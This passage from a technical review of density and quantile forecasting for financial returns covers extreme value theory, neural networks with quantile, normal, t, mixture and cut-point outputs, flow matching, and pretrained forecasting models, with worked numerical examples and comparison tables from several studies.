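One remedy is to pool many assets, so that a shared model learns the tail from all of them. In a simulation by Baruník and colleagues, where the true quantiles were known, a network trained on 100 stocks had a higher error than GARCH at the 5% level (5.44 against 5.08). Trained on 2,500 stocks, it did slightly better than GARCH, with an error of 4.94. At the 1% level, the network had a lower error than GARCH with either number of stocks. Pooled observations provide less information than their count suggests, because thousands of stocks crash in the same month. Discarding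 old data leaves even fewer extreme events to learn from. Crump and colleagues tried a moving twenty-year window, found no clear improvement, and suspect that a shortage of extreme events matters more to density forecasts than changes in the market.

The usual supplement is extreme value theory, which does for the tail what the normal distribution does for averages. Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved in the 1970s that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a single family, the generalised Pareto distribution:

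$$P(L > u + y \mid L > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the heaviness of the tail. For fat tails, $\xi$ is one divided by the tail index, so Cont's range of two to five means a $\xi$ between 0.5 and 0.2. If a share $k$ of days exceed the threshold, the VaR for a smaller probability $p$ is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p}{k}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right].$$

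Suppose 50 of 1,000 days have losses above 2%, and the fit to those 50 excesses gives $\beta$ = 0.8 and $\xi$ = 0.25. The 1% VaR is then 3.59%, the 0.1% VaR is 7.31%, and the 1% ES is 5.18%. The analyst uses 50 observations instead of ten and can forecast losses larger than any in the sample.

The data still limit the precision of the estimates, though. The standard error of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.18. If $\xi$ were 0.40, which is within one standard error of the estimate, the 1% VaR would be 3.81% and the 0.1% VaR 9.56%. The estimates are fairly stable just beyond the data and much less stable further out.

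Fitting a Pareto distribution to the excesses also assumes that they behave alike over time, which clustering violates. An analyst can use quantile regression to set a threshold that moves with the market, at a level such as 5% where there are enough data, and then fit the distribution to the rescaled excesses. A common alternative is to fit it to the rescaled surprises of a GARCH model, so that filtered historical simulation can produce surprises worse than any in the past data.

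### A quantile network for stock returns worldwide

Baruník and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, forecasting the distribution of each stock's return over the next 22 trading days. Their network uses 176 features per stock: 153 characteristics that earlier research had linked to returns, such as size, value and momentum; 18 measures of the stock's volatility; and five measures of the market's recent average return. The 37 quantile levels run from 0.005% to 99.995%, and 20 of them lie outside the middle 80% of the distribution.

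The network models a stock's position within the market separately from the volatility of the market as a whole. The first stage forecasts quantiles of the return divided by $\bar\sigma_t$, the average volatility across all stocks. A four-node layer compresses the information about each stock into four numbers, as many as the skewed t has parameters. The second stage multiplies the quantiles by $\bar\sigma_t$ and by a correction factor from a small network whose only input is market volatility. For example, if the first stage gives a 5% quantile of −1.4 and $\bar\sigma_t$ is 12%, the product is −16.8%, and a correction of 0.9 makes it −15.1%. The correction lowers the scale in crises, when recent volatility overstates future volatility, and raises it in very calm markets. Training minimises the pinball loss on both the scaled and the raw returns.

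They trained on US stocks only, using data that starts in 1973 and adding a year at a time. They tested from 1995 to 2018 in the United States, Europe, Japan and the Asia-Pacific region. The table gives the average pinball loss over the 37 levels, multiplied by 100.

| Model | US | Europe | Japan | Asia-Pacific | US, liquid stocks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH | 2.659 | 2.669 | 2.050 | 3.416 | 1.899 |
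| Linear quantile model | 2.592 | 2.520 | 2.020 | 3.143 | 1.874 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 2.564 | 2.494 | 2.001 | 3.123 | 1.870 |
| Two-stage network | 2.550 | 2.494 | 1.992 | 3.106 | 1.858 |

The two-stage network beats GARCH by 4% in the United States (2% among liquid stocks) and by 3% to 9% in the regions it never trained on. It beats the ordinary two-layer network by about half a percent in the US and shows no gain over it in Europe. The linear quantile model achieves between half and nine tenths of the improvement over GARCH, depending on the region, so most of the benefit seems to come from forecasting quantiles with many pooled features, and less from the architecture. The CRPS skill score against GARCH is 2.6% for all US stocks and 1.1% for liquid ones.

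The gain is larger than average in the lower tail. For all US stocks, the loss is 13% below GARCH's at the 1% level and 1% below it at the median. At the most extreme levels, the two-stage network has no clear advantage over the simpler ones. Baruník and colleagues leave VaR backtesting to future work.

Random forests and boosted trees did worse than the linear quantile model in every region, in a comparison over a shorter list of seven quantile levels. Among liquid US stocks they also did worse than GARCH. They used the same 176 features, in which stock volatilities are divided by the market average, so they may have had little information about how turbulent the whole market was.

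In a further test on US stocks from 2019 to 2023, the two-stage network's lead over GARCH shrank to 2.5%. The two-stage network also beat the two-layer network by 0.8%, which could be chance.

### The mean from the distribution, and the quantiles that pay

The mean is the average of all quantiles, $\int_0^1 q_\tau\, d\tau$, so a quantile model also yields a point forecast. For all US stocks, the mean from the two-stage network explained 1.63% of the variation in returns out of sample, compared with 0.65% for a two-layer network trained directly on squared error. For liquid US stocks, the figures were 0.32% and −0.68%, where a negative figure means the model did worse than a forecast of zero. The pinball loss probably helps because a handful of extreme returns can't dominate training as they can with squared error.

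The comparison changes both the loss and the architecture, though. Baruník and colleagues also report the intermediate case, a two-layer network trained on quantiles. For all US stocks, its mean explained 1.00%, about a third of the way from the direct forecast to the two-stage one. Among liquid stocks the figure was −0.98%, worse than the direct forecast. For the stocks that large investors can trade, then, the improvement seems to come from treating market volatility separately, and deriving the mean from a distribution did not help by itself.

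The two-stage forecasts also did better in portfolios that buy the tenth of stocks with the highest forecast mean and sell short the lowest tenth. Among liquid US stocks, these portfolios earned 2.35% a month with the two-stage forecasts and 1.62% with the direct ones. From 2019 to 2023, the returns were 1.81% and 1.30%, and the difference was no longer significant.

They then ranked stocks by individual quantiles instead of the mean, to see which parts of the distribution are priced, meaning investors earn more for holding stocks that rank high. The table shows the monthly return on the long-short portfolio in the United States.

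| Quantile used for ranking | All stocks | Liquid stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09% | 0.79% |
| 10% | 1.53% | 0.87% |
| 30% | 2.37% | 1.14% |
| 50% | 4.70% | 2.21% |
| 60% | 5.56% | 2.11% |
| 70% | 4.90% | 1.18% |
| 90% | 1.37% | 0.15% |
| 99% | 0.39% | −0.23% |

Only the central quantiles earn reliable returns. Among liquid stocks, returns for quantiles below 40% or above 70% are not distinguishable from zero. The figures for all stocks give the smallest companies the same weight as the largest, and few investors could have traded at the prices used.

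This pattern is roughly what we would expect if the mean is slightly predictable and volatility earns no steady reward. Suppose one stock has an expected return of 1% and a standard deviation of 12%, and another has 0% and 6%. Under normal distributions, their 5% quantiles are −18.7% and −9.9%, so ranking by that quantile puts the second stock higher, mostly because it is less volatile, whereas ranking by the median reverses the order. Rankings by a tail quantile are largely rankings by volatility. Portfolios sorted on forecast volatility earned no significant return among liquid stocks in any of the four regions, nor did those sorted on forecast skewness or kurtosis.

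## Neural networks that output a distribution

A neural network passes its inputs through hidden layers to a final layer, the output head, which produces the forecast. A head for point forecasts returns one number. To get a distribution, the modeller can replace the head and the loss and keep the hidden layers, which researchers call the architecture or backbone. The quantile networks in the previous section are one example. Other heads return a mean and a variance, the parameters of a fat-tailed distribution, the probabilities that the outcome falls below fixed levels, or simulated outcomes.

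### A point forecast plus its past errors

The simplest way to get a distribution from a network that makes point forecasts requires no change to the network, even to its head. The analyst computes the standard deviation of the network's past errors and treats the outcome as normally distributed around the point forecast with that standard deviation. He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, draw 500 simulated outcomes around each point forecast in this way, with a separate standard deviation for each horizon.

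The weakness of this conversion is that it uses the same spread every day. *ProbRes* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which tomorrow's variance is $1 + 0.5x^2$, where $x$ is today's value. The long-run variance is 2, so the conversion always uses a standard deviation of 1.41 and puts the 1% VaR at 3.29. After a day with $x = 0$, the true standard deviation is 1, and the chance that losses exceed that VaR is about 0.05%. After a day with $x = 4$, the true standard deviation is 3, and the chance is almost 14%.

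Wang and colleagues fix this without changing the point model. They train a second network to forecast the logarithm of the squared error from recent errors, divide each past error by its forecast spread, and draw from the scaled errors to simulate future outcomes. This is filtered historical simulation with a network in place of GARCH. Forecasting the logarithm keeps the spread positive but biases it downward. With normal errors, the average log squared error is 1.27 below the log of the variance, so the estimated spread is 53% of the true one. The bias cancels in the simulation because the same factor makes the scaled errors too large. The method still assumes that the scaled errors have the same shape every day, and like the random-forest wrapper described earlier, it can underestimate the spread if the errors come from the training data.

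### A mean and a variance

A head with two outputs, $a$ and $b$, can forecast the spread directly. The mean is $\mu = a$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \log(1+e^b)$, which is always positive. The loss is the normal log score again, $\log\sigma + (y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, but $\sigma$ now varies from case to case. The first term penalizes wide forecasts, and the second penalizes narrow forecasts when the miss is large. For a given mean, the expected loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the expected squared miss.

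Under the log score, training adjusts $\mu$ in proportion to the slope of the loss, $(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ can concentrate training on cases that the network already fits well. Suppose the errors and the forecast spread are both about 0.1 in one group of cases and about 1 in another. The slope is then about 0.1/0.01 = 10 in the first group and 1 in the second, whereas under squared error the slopes would be proportional to 0.1 and 1. The second group therefore gets less of the training and keeps its wide spread.

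Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained networks on a sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained on squared error learned the curve in 100,000 updates. A network that output a mean and a variance and was trained on the log score had still not learned it after ten million. Where this network fitted the curve badly, its predicted spread was large, although the data had almost none.

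As a remedy, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each case's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treat this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The pull on the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. At $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary log score, and at $\beta = 1$ the mean trains as it would under squared error. They found that $\beta = 0.5$ was generally the best compromise, and at that value both groups in the example pull with a strength of 1.

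How much this problem matters for returns is less clear. Returns are noisier on turbulent days than on calm ones, so turbulent days should count for less when the network estimates the mean. If calm days have a standard deviation of 0.5% and turbulent days 1.5%, the log score gives a calm day nine times the weight of a turbulent one, which is efficient if those standard deviations are correct. The problem is more likely with targets that are predictable but hard to fit, such as realised volatility.

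Overfitting is the more familiar danger. If a flexible network reproduces a training return exactly, it can lower the loss without limit by shrinking $\sigma$ towards zero for that case, and its predicted distributions for new data will then be far too narrow. Modellers usually set a minimum value for $\sigma$ and stop training when the score on held-out data stops improving.

### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the model

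The sine curve also shows why a forecast's spread is hard to interpret. The spread can be wide because outcomes vary or because the network has learned badly. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. A mean-and-variance head is meant to estimate the noise, but a single trained network does not show how much its forecast would change if training started from different random weights.

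An ensemble measures this by training several networks and comparing them. If network $m$ of $M$ forecasts mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average mean, the variance of the combined forecast is

$$\frac1M\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac1M\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2 .$$

The first part estimates the noise in returns, and the second measures the disagreement among the networks. Suppose three networks forecast daily returns with means of −0.2%, 0.1% and 0.4% and standard deviations of 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%. The average of their variances is 1.22 and the variance of their means is 0.06, so the combined standard deviation is 1.13%. On an unusual day, the same networks might forecast means of −1.4%, 0.1% and 1.6% with the same standard deviations. The variance of the means is then 1.5, and the combined standard deviation rises to 1.65%.

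Networks can also predict different spreads, and averaging normal distributions of different widths gives the forecast fatter tails, as pooling calm and turbulent days does. Averaging the densities also gives some protection against a poor forecast from one network. If one network gives the outcome a density of 0.40 and another 0.04, their log scores are 0.92 and 3.22, which average 2.07, but the averaged density of 0.22 has a better score of 1.51. By Jensen's inequality, the averaged density never scores worse than the average of the individual scores.

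A Bayesian neural network serves the same purpose by treating the weights as uncertain. It starts from a prior distribution over weights, updates it with the data, and averages the forecasts over the updated distribution. The exact calculation is infeasible for all but very small networks, so people use approximations. An ensemble can serve as a crude one.

Neither method helps with mistakes that all the networks share. If the training data contain no currency crisis, every network in the ensemble may confidently forecast a calm week before one. For a single asset's daily return, the noise is usually much larger than the disagreement between the networks, so an ensemble improves the forecast less than a good choice of distribution shape does.

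### Fat tails and skew

A normal head has thin tails on any given day, however well it forecasts the spread. The simplest change is a third output, the degrees of freedom $\nu$ of a Student's t distribution. The log score becomes

$$\log\sigma + \frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right) + C(\nu),$$

where $C(\nu)$ collects the terms that depend only on $\nu$. Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the raw t distribution, not its standard deviation. An outcome ten scales from the centre costs 50.9 under a normal distribution with the same $\sigma$, but 10.1 under a t with five degrees of freedom. One crash therefore has much less influence on training. It even pulls less on the mean than a move of two scales does, since the pull weakens once the loss starts to grow only logarithmically.

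Michańków added a fourth output for skew and compared normal, t and skewed-t heads on six share indices. He used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from day to day, and a convolutional network, which looks for short local patterns. Each forecast used the last ten days of returns and volatility estimates, and he retrained the networks every 504 days on all the data so far. The table gives the LSTM results.

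| Head | Log score, S&P 500 | CRPS, S&P 500 | Exceptions to 1% VaR, S&P 500 | Exceptions to 1% VaR, range over six indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.263 | 0.515 | 1.97% | 1.24% to 1.97% |
| Student's t | 1.210 | 0.514 | 1.01% | 0.68% to 1.20% |
| Skewed t | 1.193 | 0.509 | 0.84% | 0.32% to 0.88% |

Moving from the normal to the skewed t raises the density at the typical outcome by about 7% but improves the CRPS by only 1%, which fits the CRPS's weak response to the tails. In every index, losses exceeded VaR too often with the normal head and too rarely with the skewed t, although the skewed t had the best scores. On the Korean index, the skewed t led on both log score and CRPS, but losses exceeded its 1% VaR on only 0.44% of days and its 5% VaR on 3.37%. A bank that chose its model by average score would have held too much capital there.

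Michańków compared the networks with GARCH only on exception rates, so his results do not show whether a network's whole distribution is better than that of a GARCH model with t-distributed shocks, which is a more demanding test.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting*, come closer to answering it by putting a very small network, with 97 parameters, inside a volatility model. The network doesn't forecast the volatility. It learns the shape of the standardised shock $z$, through the function $\phi(z) = -\,d\log p(z)/dz$, the downward slope of the log density $p$. For a normal distribution $\phi(z) = z$, and for fat tails the curve flattens. Integrating $\phi$ gives back the density, which they then rescale to mean zero and variance one. The same function also determines how the log variance $f$ reacts to a shock:

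$$f_{t+1} = \omega + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(z_t\phi(z_t) - 1\big) + \beta f_t .$$

With normal shocks, the term that $\alpha$ multiplies is $\tfrac12(16-1) = 7.5$ after a move of four standard deviations. With t-distributed shocks and about eight degrees of freedom, as they estimated for British shares, it is 2.8, because one large move is weaker evidence that volatility has changed when the distribution has fat tails.

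They forecast eight share indices daily from January 2020 to May 2026, refitting every day. One of their four versions of the network model had the best log score in seven of the eight, but it beat the t distribution by only 0.002 to 0.008. The t distribution beat the normal by 0.014 to 0.052, so most of the gain came from allowing fat tails, and learning their exact shape added little. In the first half of 2020 the network models led in all eight markets by wider margins, though that period is only about 120 days.

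The ranking also depended on the target. A version with little training had the lowest joint loss for VaR and ES in six of the eight markets, even though a statistical test excluded it from the best models on log score in every market.

For still heavier tails, *DeepLévy* uses stable distributions, whose density generally has no formula, so its networks can't train on the log score. They train instead on the characteristic function, which is the average of $e^{i\tau Y}$ at each frequency $\tau$ and does have a formula. The loss is the squared distance between the forecast's characteristic function and $e^{i\tau y}$ for the observed outcome, weighted towards low frequencies. *DeepLévy* caps the tail index at 1.95, so every forecast has infinite variance. This cap is below Cont's range for returns, so the tails are probably too heavy for most financial series.

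### Mixtures of normals

A mixture head returns $K$ normal distributions and a weight for each:

$$p(y) = \sum_{k=1}^K \pi_k\, N(y;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2), \qquad \sum_k \pi_k = 1 .$$

The loss is $-\log p(y)$. With four components, the head has twelve outputs per forecast, and a softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. Components with the same centre but different widths produce fat tails, while components with different centres can produce skew or several peaks.

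For the drug company awaiting a regulator's decision, a network could put half the probability on returns near −20% and half on returns near +20%. Its inputs would have to include the date of the decision, because a large move can't be predicted from a history of quiet returns.

Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026) study a similar case, price bubbles, in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*. A bubble under way will either keep growing or collapse, and the point forecast falls between the two, where the price is unlikely to be. They fit a bubble model to the data, simulate from it, and train a mixture network on the simulations.

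Dumitrescu and colleagues use skewed-t components instead of normal ones because a finite mixture of normals has thin tails. Far enough out, only the widest component matters, and it is normal. For example, a mixture with 90% weight on a standard deviation of 1 and 10% on a standard deviation of 3 has an excess kurtosis of 5.3, which is typical of daily returns. But under this mixture a loss of 20 is about thirty million times rarer than a loss of 10, whereas with a tail index of 3 it is eight times rarer. They confine the degrees of freedom of the skewed-t components to between 2 and 100.

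Rare extreme cases also contribute little to an average log score, so the researchers give them more weight in training. If 2% of the training cases start from an extreme price, each counts fifty times, so together they matter about as much as all the others. The weight depends on the price at the time of the forecast, not on the outcome, which avoids the forecaster's dilemma. But the researchers warn that the weighted network overestimates the chance of extremes everywhere. They correct this afterwards on separate data by checking how often outcomes fell below each forecast quantile in similar conditions.

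### Probabilities at cut points

A head can also avoid choosing a shape. Baruník and Hanus (2024), in *Taming data-driven probability distributions*, take quantiles of past returns as fixed cut points $q_1 < \dots < q_p$ and train a network to output the probability that the next return falls below each of them. A quantile network fixes the probability and forecasts the return, and this one does the opposite. With $p_j$ for the forecast probability at cut point $j$, and $I_j$ equal to one if the return was at most $q_j$ and zero otherwise, the loss for one day is

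$$-\frac1p\sum_j \big[I_j\log p_j + (1-I_j)\log(1-p_j)\big] + \lambda\sum_j \max(p_j - p_{j+1},0).$$

The first part of the loss is the average log score of $p$ yes-or-no forecasts. The second part penalises cumulative probabilities that fall as the cut point rises, which is impossible in a valid distribution. The penalty discourages such forecasts but does not rule them out.

Unlike the log loss of the binned classifier described earlier, this loss depends on the order of the intervals. Suppose the cut points are −2, 0 and 2 and the outcome is −1. One forecast gives the four intervals probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. The classifier's log loss is 0.69 for both, because each gives the correct interval a probability of 0.5. The losses summed over the cut points are 0.72 for the first forecast and 0.97 for the second, which puts more probability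 on the interval farthest from the outcome.

Baruník and Hanus forecast daily returns on 29 liquid US stocks using ten cut points. They averaged three trained networks and tested on the last 327 days of a sample ending in August 2018. The benchmark was an earlier logistic model whose coefficients vary smoothly across cut points. With the same inputs as the benchmark, networks with one hidden layer had a better CRPS for 20 of the 29 stocks, and networks with three had a better CRPS for 8. With five measures from one-minute prices as inputs, such as realised volatility, networks of every size tested had a better CRPS than the benchmark for 26 or 27 stocks.

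The benchmark did not include those inputs, because adding them would have given it too many parameters. The gain therefore probably comes as much from the intraday data as from the network, and a simple model with realised volatility as its only input would have been a fairer benchmark. With ten evenly spaced levels, at most one or two cut points fall in the worst tenth of outcomes, so a 1% VaR depends mostly on how the modeller fills in the rest of the curve.

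### Models that generate samples

Generative models have no formula for the forecast distribution that a user can read off. They turn random numbers into possible outcomes, and the user draws as many as needed. Flow matching is one of the simpler kinds. Training goes through these steps:

1. Take an observed outcome $R$ and draw a random number $z_0$ from a normal distribution.
2. Pick a random time $u$ between 0 and 1 and go that far along the straight line between them, to $z_u = (1-u)z_0 + uR$.
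3. Train a model by least squares to predict the velocity $R - z_0$ from $z_u$, $u$ and the market conditions of the day.

To forecast, the user draws $z_0$ and follows the predicted velocity from $u=0$ to $u=1$. Many lines cross at the same point with different velocities, and a model trained by least squares learns their average. Following this average velocity still produces outcomes with the right distribution if the model has learned it accurately. The method also works for whole price paths, where $R$ is a list of future values and the simulated paths preserve the dependence between days.

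Vercellino (2026), in *Flowz*, applied flow matching to the errors of existing forecasts, a more ambitious version of the simple conversion. For 24 US stocks and four simple models, he learned the distribution of each model's errors up to 160 trading days ahead, then added simulated errors to new forecasts. For comparison, he tried a plain correction, which shifts and rescales a normal distribution to fit past errors. The table gives the change in CRPS skill at horizons of 40 to 160 days. A negative number means the original model was better alone.

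| Model corrected | Plain correction against the original | Flow matching against the original |
|---|---|---|
| EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) | +8.8% | +30.7% |
| ARIMA (linear model of past changes) | −12.1% | −20.9% |
| ARFIMA (ARIMA with longer memory) | −23.1% | −38.2% |
| Structural (slowly drifting level or trend) | −11.4% | −19.5% |

The one success was in correcting a very bad forecast. The EWMA model estimates a stock's drift from roughly the last ten days and extends it in a straight line for up to 160 days. If a stock has no drift and a daily standard deviation of 2%, this estimate still has a standard deviation of about 0.46% a day. Over 160 days, that becomes an error of 73 percentage points, compared with a typical price move of 25. Flow matching reduced the error, but its CRPS of 26.8 was still almost twice the uncorrected ARIMA model's 13.9.

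For the three sensible models, the error patterns learned from 2016–2019 forecasts did not carry over to 2022–2026. Vercellino never refitted the error model during the test, so regular updating might help. The plain correction also failed there, which suggests that the past errors were a poor guide and that flow matching followed them more closely. He also drew only 300 paths per forecast, so a 1% quantile rests on about three of them.

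### Four architectures and three heads

He and Zhang tested whether the head or the architecture matters more. They used 1,832 monthly S&P 500 log returns from 1871 to 2023 and forecast 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead from the previous 60 months. They compared four architectures. TimesNet searches for repeating cycles, DLinear fits a linear model to trend and seasonal parts, N-BEATS stacks blocks that each work on what the earlier ones left unexplained, and iTransformer uses the attention mechanism found in language models. They gave each architecture a point head, a normal head and a four-component mixture head. They trained the point head on the Huber loss, which is squared error for small misses and absolute error for large ones, and used the spread of its training errors to convert its output into a distribution.

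The tests cover five periods of 128 months. Each run trains only on data from before its test period and is repeated from three random starting points. The table shows CRPS skill relative to TimesNet with a point head, averaged over the four horizons.

| Architecture | Point head | Normal head | Mixture head |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0.00% | +1.07% | +4.16% |
| DLinear | −0.16% | +0.46% | +2.35% |
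| N-BEATS | −0.10% | +3.59% | +4.84% |
| iTransformer | −0.11% | −0.38% | +3.02% |
| Average | −0.09% | +1.18% | +3.59% |

Architecture hardly matters with a point head. Squared error also could not separate any of the twelve combinations, so a leaderboard based on it would have ranked them by chance. Replacing the point head with a mixture improves the CRPS for every architecture, by 3.7 percentage points on average. Architecture does matter when the head outputs a distribution. With a normal head, N-BEATS leads iTransformer by 4.0 points, which is more than the average gain from changing the head, so the paper's title overstates its result.

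The mixture's 90% intervals contained 88% to 93% of outcomes, while the point head's contained 96%. The point head's constant spread was too wide, probably because its training errors include the 1930s. The mixture's advantage over a single normal was greatest in some turbulent periods. With TimesNet, the advantage reached 13.9% in the 1970s at the twelve-month horizon, but the mixture did 5.3% worse than the single normal in the 2008 crisis at the one-month horizon. Varying the number of components between two and eight made almost no difference.

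At one month, the mixture's pinball loss was 8.9% lower than the point head's at the 5% quantile but 7.2% higher at the 1% quantile, as one would expect of a mixture of thin-tailed parts. He and Zhang suggest fitting the tail separately with extreme value theory. The effect on capital also varied. The 97.5% ES was 9.75% of the portfolio's value for TimesNet with a point head and 14.02% with a mixture, but 9.36% for N-BEATS with a mixture. The N-BEATS mixture passed Kupiec's test of the number of exceptions in all five periods, but the test had little power to reject it, because a correct 1% VaR has only about one exception in 128 months.

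The gains in the table have weaker statistical support than they appear to. He and Zhang computed bootstrap intervals for twelve of the mixture results by resampling the five test periods. Eleven exclude zero, but the interval for the best result, N-BEATS at one month, runs from −2.31% to +3.89%. The reported gain of 6.42% lies outside that interval, and the N-BEATS gain at three months also lies outside its interval. They attribute the one-month discrepancy to large differences between periods. A paired test favoured the mixture over the point head for all 16 combinations of architecture and horizon, but it used only five periods, and they call the result suggestive.

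A GARCH model with a mixture fitted to its rescaled surprises beat every network at one month, with a skill of +12.92%, but scored −50.52% at six months. He and Zhang conclude that heads matter most at short horizons and architectures at long ones, because GARCH forecasts return to their long-run average. This explanation seems incomplete. A GARCH forecast that has returned to its average is a normal distribution with a constant spread, which is nearly what the point head produces, so it should score close to zero. The much lower score suggests that something else was wrong with the longer GARCH forecasts, perhaps their scale.

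The GARCH results also reverse the ranking of the heads. At one month, GARCH scored +17.0% with the point conversion, +14.6% with a normal and +12.9% with the mixture. The mixture seems to add nothing when the underlying model already forecasts the variance well. Other GARCH fits in the same paper, with normal or skewed-t shocks, scored between −0.75% and +0.34% at that horizon, so the size of GARCH's lead is uncertain.

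On other data the gains were smaller or absent. For daily S&P 500 returns, the mixture's average skill was +0.97%. For the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, it was +3.84%, while a single normal scored −24.4% because it could not represent sudden spikes. On ten-year Treasury yields every head did worse than the baseline, and on the euro–dollar rate the mixture and point heads were nearly tied.

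A simple trading rule based on the forecasts lost 41% to 50% a year, while holding the index earned 8%. These losses are weak evidence about the forecasts, because the rule bet against the sign of the forecast mean, and bet more when the distribution was narrower. The forecasts had the right sign in about 60% of months, mostly because share prices usually rise, so the rule usually bet on a fall. Its positions were also large enough to make its volatility several times the market's.

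### How much data the flexible models need

The true distribution of real returns is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a model failed because it was badly designed or because it had too little data. In *FinStressTS*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead generated artificial markets in 30 settings, built from six mechanisms: volatility clustering, volatility with several time scales, fat-tailed shocks, switches between regimes, jumps that trigger more jumps, and long inactive stretches. Each setting had 50 series of 2,000 steps, of which 1,200 steps, or nearly five years of daily data, were for training.

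Of the six probabilistic models, DeepAR, a recurrent network with a normal head, had the best CRPS in 24 of the 30 settings. More flexible models, including one based on flow matching, overtook it in some settings with regime switches or long inactive stretches, where a single normal has the wrong shape. The flexible models needed two to three times as much data to become competitive, because they had to learn the distribution's shape from scratch. When the mechanism was stable, DeepAR's scores settled after few observations.

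Part of DeepAR's lead comes from the experimental design because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a normal distribution with a changing spread is close to how the volatility-clustering series were made. The choice of score helps explain why DeepAR also won all five settings with fat-tailed shocks, despite its normal output. Sun and colleagues measured the CRPS of the sum of all 50 series, and summing averages out many of the individual shocks. A test on each series, with a score more sensitive to the tails, might have favoured a t or mixture head.

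The data requirement is still a serious obstacle in finance. If a head that outputs a normal distribution can learn from five years of daily returns, a flexible model would need ten to fifteen, and the market may be very different by the end of that period.

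## Pretrained models that return distributions without task-specific training

Flexible models need more data than most financial series contain, and one solution is to learn from other data. Developers train a foundation model, also called a pretrained model, once on a large collection of datasets, and users then apply it to a new dataset without training it again. Some of these models work on tables, in which each row is a case with features and an outcome, and others forecast the next values of a time series. Many output a predictive distribution.

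### Learning from invented tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced TabPFN in 2022 as a classifier for small tables, and later versions added regression. Its basic training uses artificial data, in a loop:

1. A program draws a random rule that links features to an outcome, adds noise and generates a table.
2. The program hides the outcome in some of the rows.
3. The network reads the whole table and gives each hidden outcome a probability for every bin on a fine grid.
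4. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower the log score of these forecasts, and the loop starts again with a new rule.

A user then supplies a real table, with rows with known outcomes in place of the visible rows and new cases in place of the hidden ones. The network processes the whole table in a single pass without changing its weights, much as a chatbot can follow examples in a prompt.

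The loop trains the network to weigh the rules that could have produced the visible rows. Suppose half of the invented tables have normal outcomes with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have a standard deviation of 3. In a new table, the visible outcomes are 0.5, −1 and 2. These values are 2.6 times as likely under the narrow distribution as under the wide one, so the best forecast gives the narrow distribution 72% of the weight and the wide one 28%. A network with a low average log score has to approximate this calculation. In effect, it makes a Bayesian forecast with the table generator as its prior, so the tails of its forecasts depend partly on how often the generator produces extreme outcomes.

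TabICLv2, a rival model, outputs many quantiles instead of bin probabilities and trains on the pinball loss, which approximates the CRPS.

TabPFN's default call follows scikit-learn's convention and returns only the mean, so users have to request the quantiles or the full distribution.

TabPFN also treats the rows of a table as unordered cases, so an analyst forecasting tomorrow's return has to include the recent past as features, such as yesterday's realised volatility.

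### Quantiles and sampled paths

Developers train time-series models mostly on real series from fields such as weather, energy, retail and transport. The models differ in how they express a forecast. Amazon's original Chronos divides the range of values into bins and treats each bin like a word in a language model. It draws one value, adds it to the history and draws the next, and repeated runs give a set of simulated paths. Its successor, Chronos-Bolt, outputs the quantiles for all future steps at once. Brini (2026) notes in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* that it runs up to 250 times faster than the original. Moirai first returned a mixture of distributions, but version 2.0 is trained on a quantile loss. TiRex and Google's TimesFM also return quantiles.

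Quantiles for each step are not enough to set a risk limit over several days. If daily returns are independent and normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, each day's 5% quantile is −1.64%. Adding these quantiles over ten days gives −16.4%, but the 5% quantile of the ten-day return is −5.2%, because ten bad days in a row are very unlikely. Simulated paths avoid this problem because the user can add up the returns within each path, but estimating a 1% quantile takes hundreds of paths.

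Amazon trained Chronos-Bolt on nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%, so a user who wants a 1% VaR has to assume a shape for the tail below 10%. If the 10% quantile is −1.2%, a normal distribution gives a 1% VaR of 2.18%, while the fat-tailed t distribution in the first section gives 2.62%.

### Rankings under several scores

The October 2026 version of ScoringBench, by Landsgesell and colleagues, compares 51 models on 101 regression datasets. The table gives the mean rank of some of these models, where lower is better. The 90% interval score is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

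| Model | RMSE | CRPS | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular (pretrained) | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | 9.9 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| TabPFN-2.5, further trained on squared error | 14.1 | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 15.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| TabPFN-2.6 (pretrained) | 18.1 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| Forest that generates samples | 35.5 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| Boosted trees with a normal output | 37.9 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

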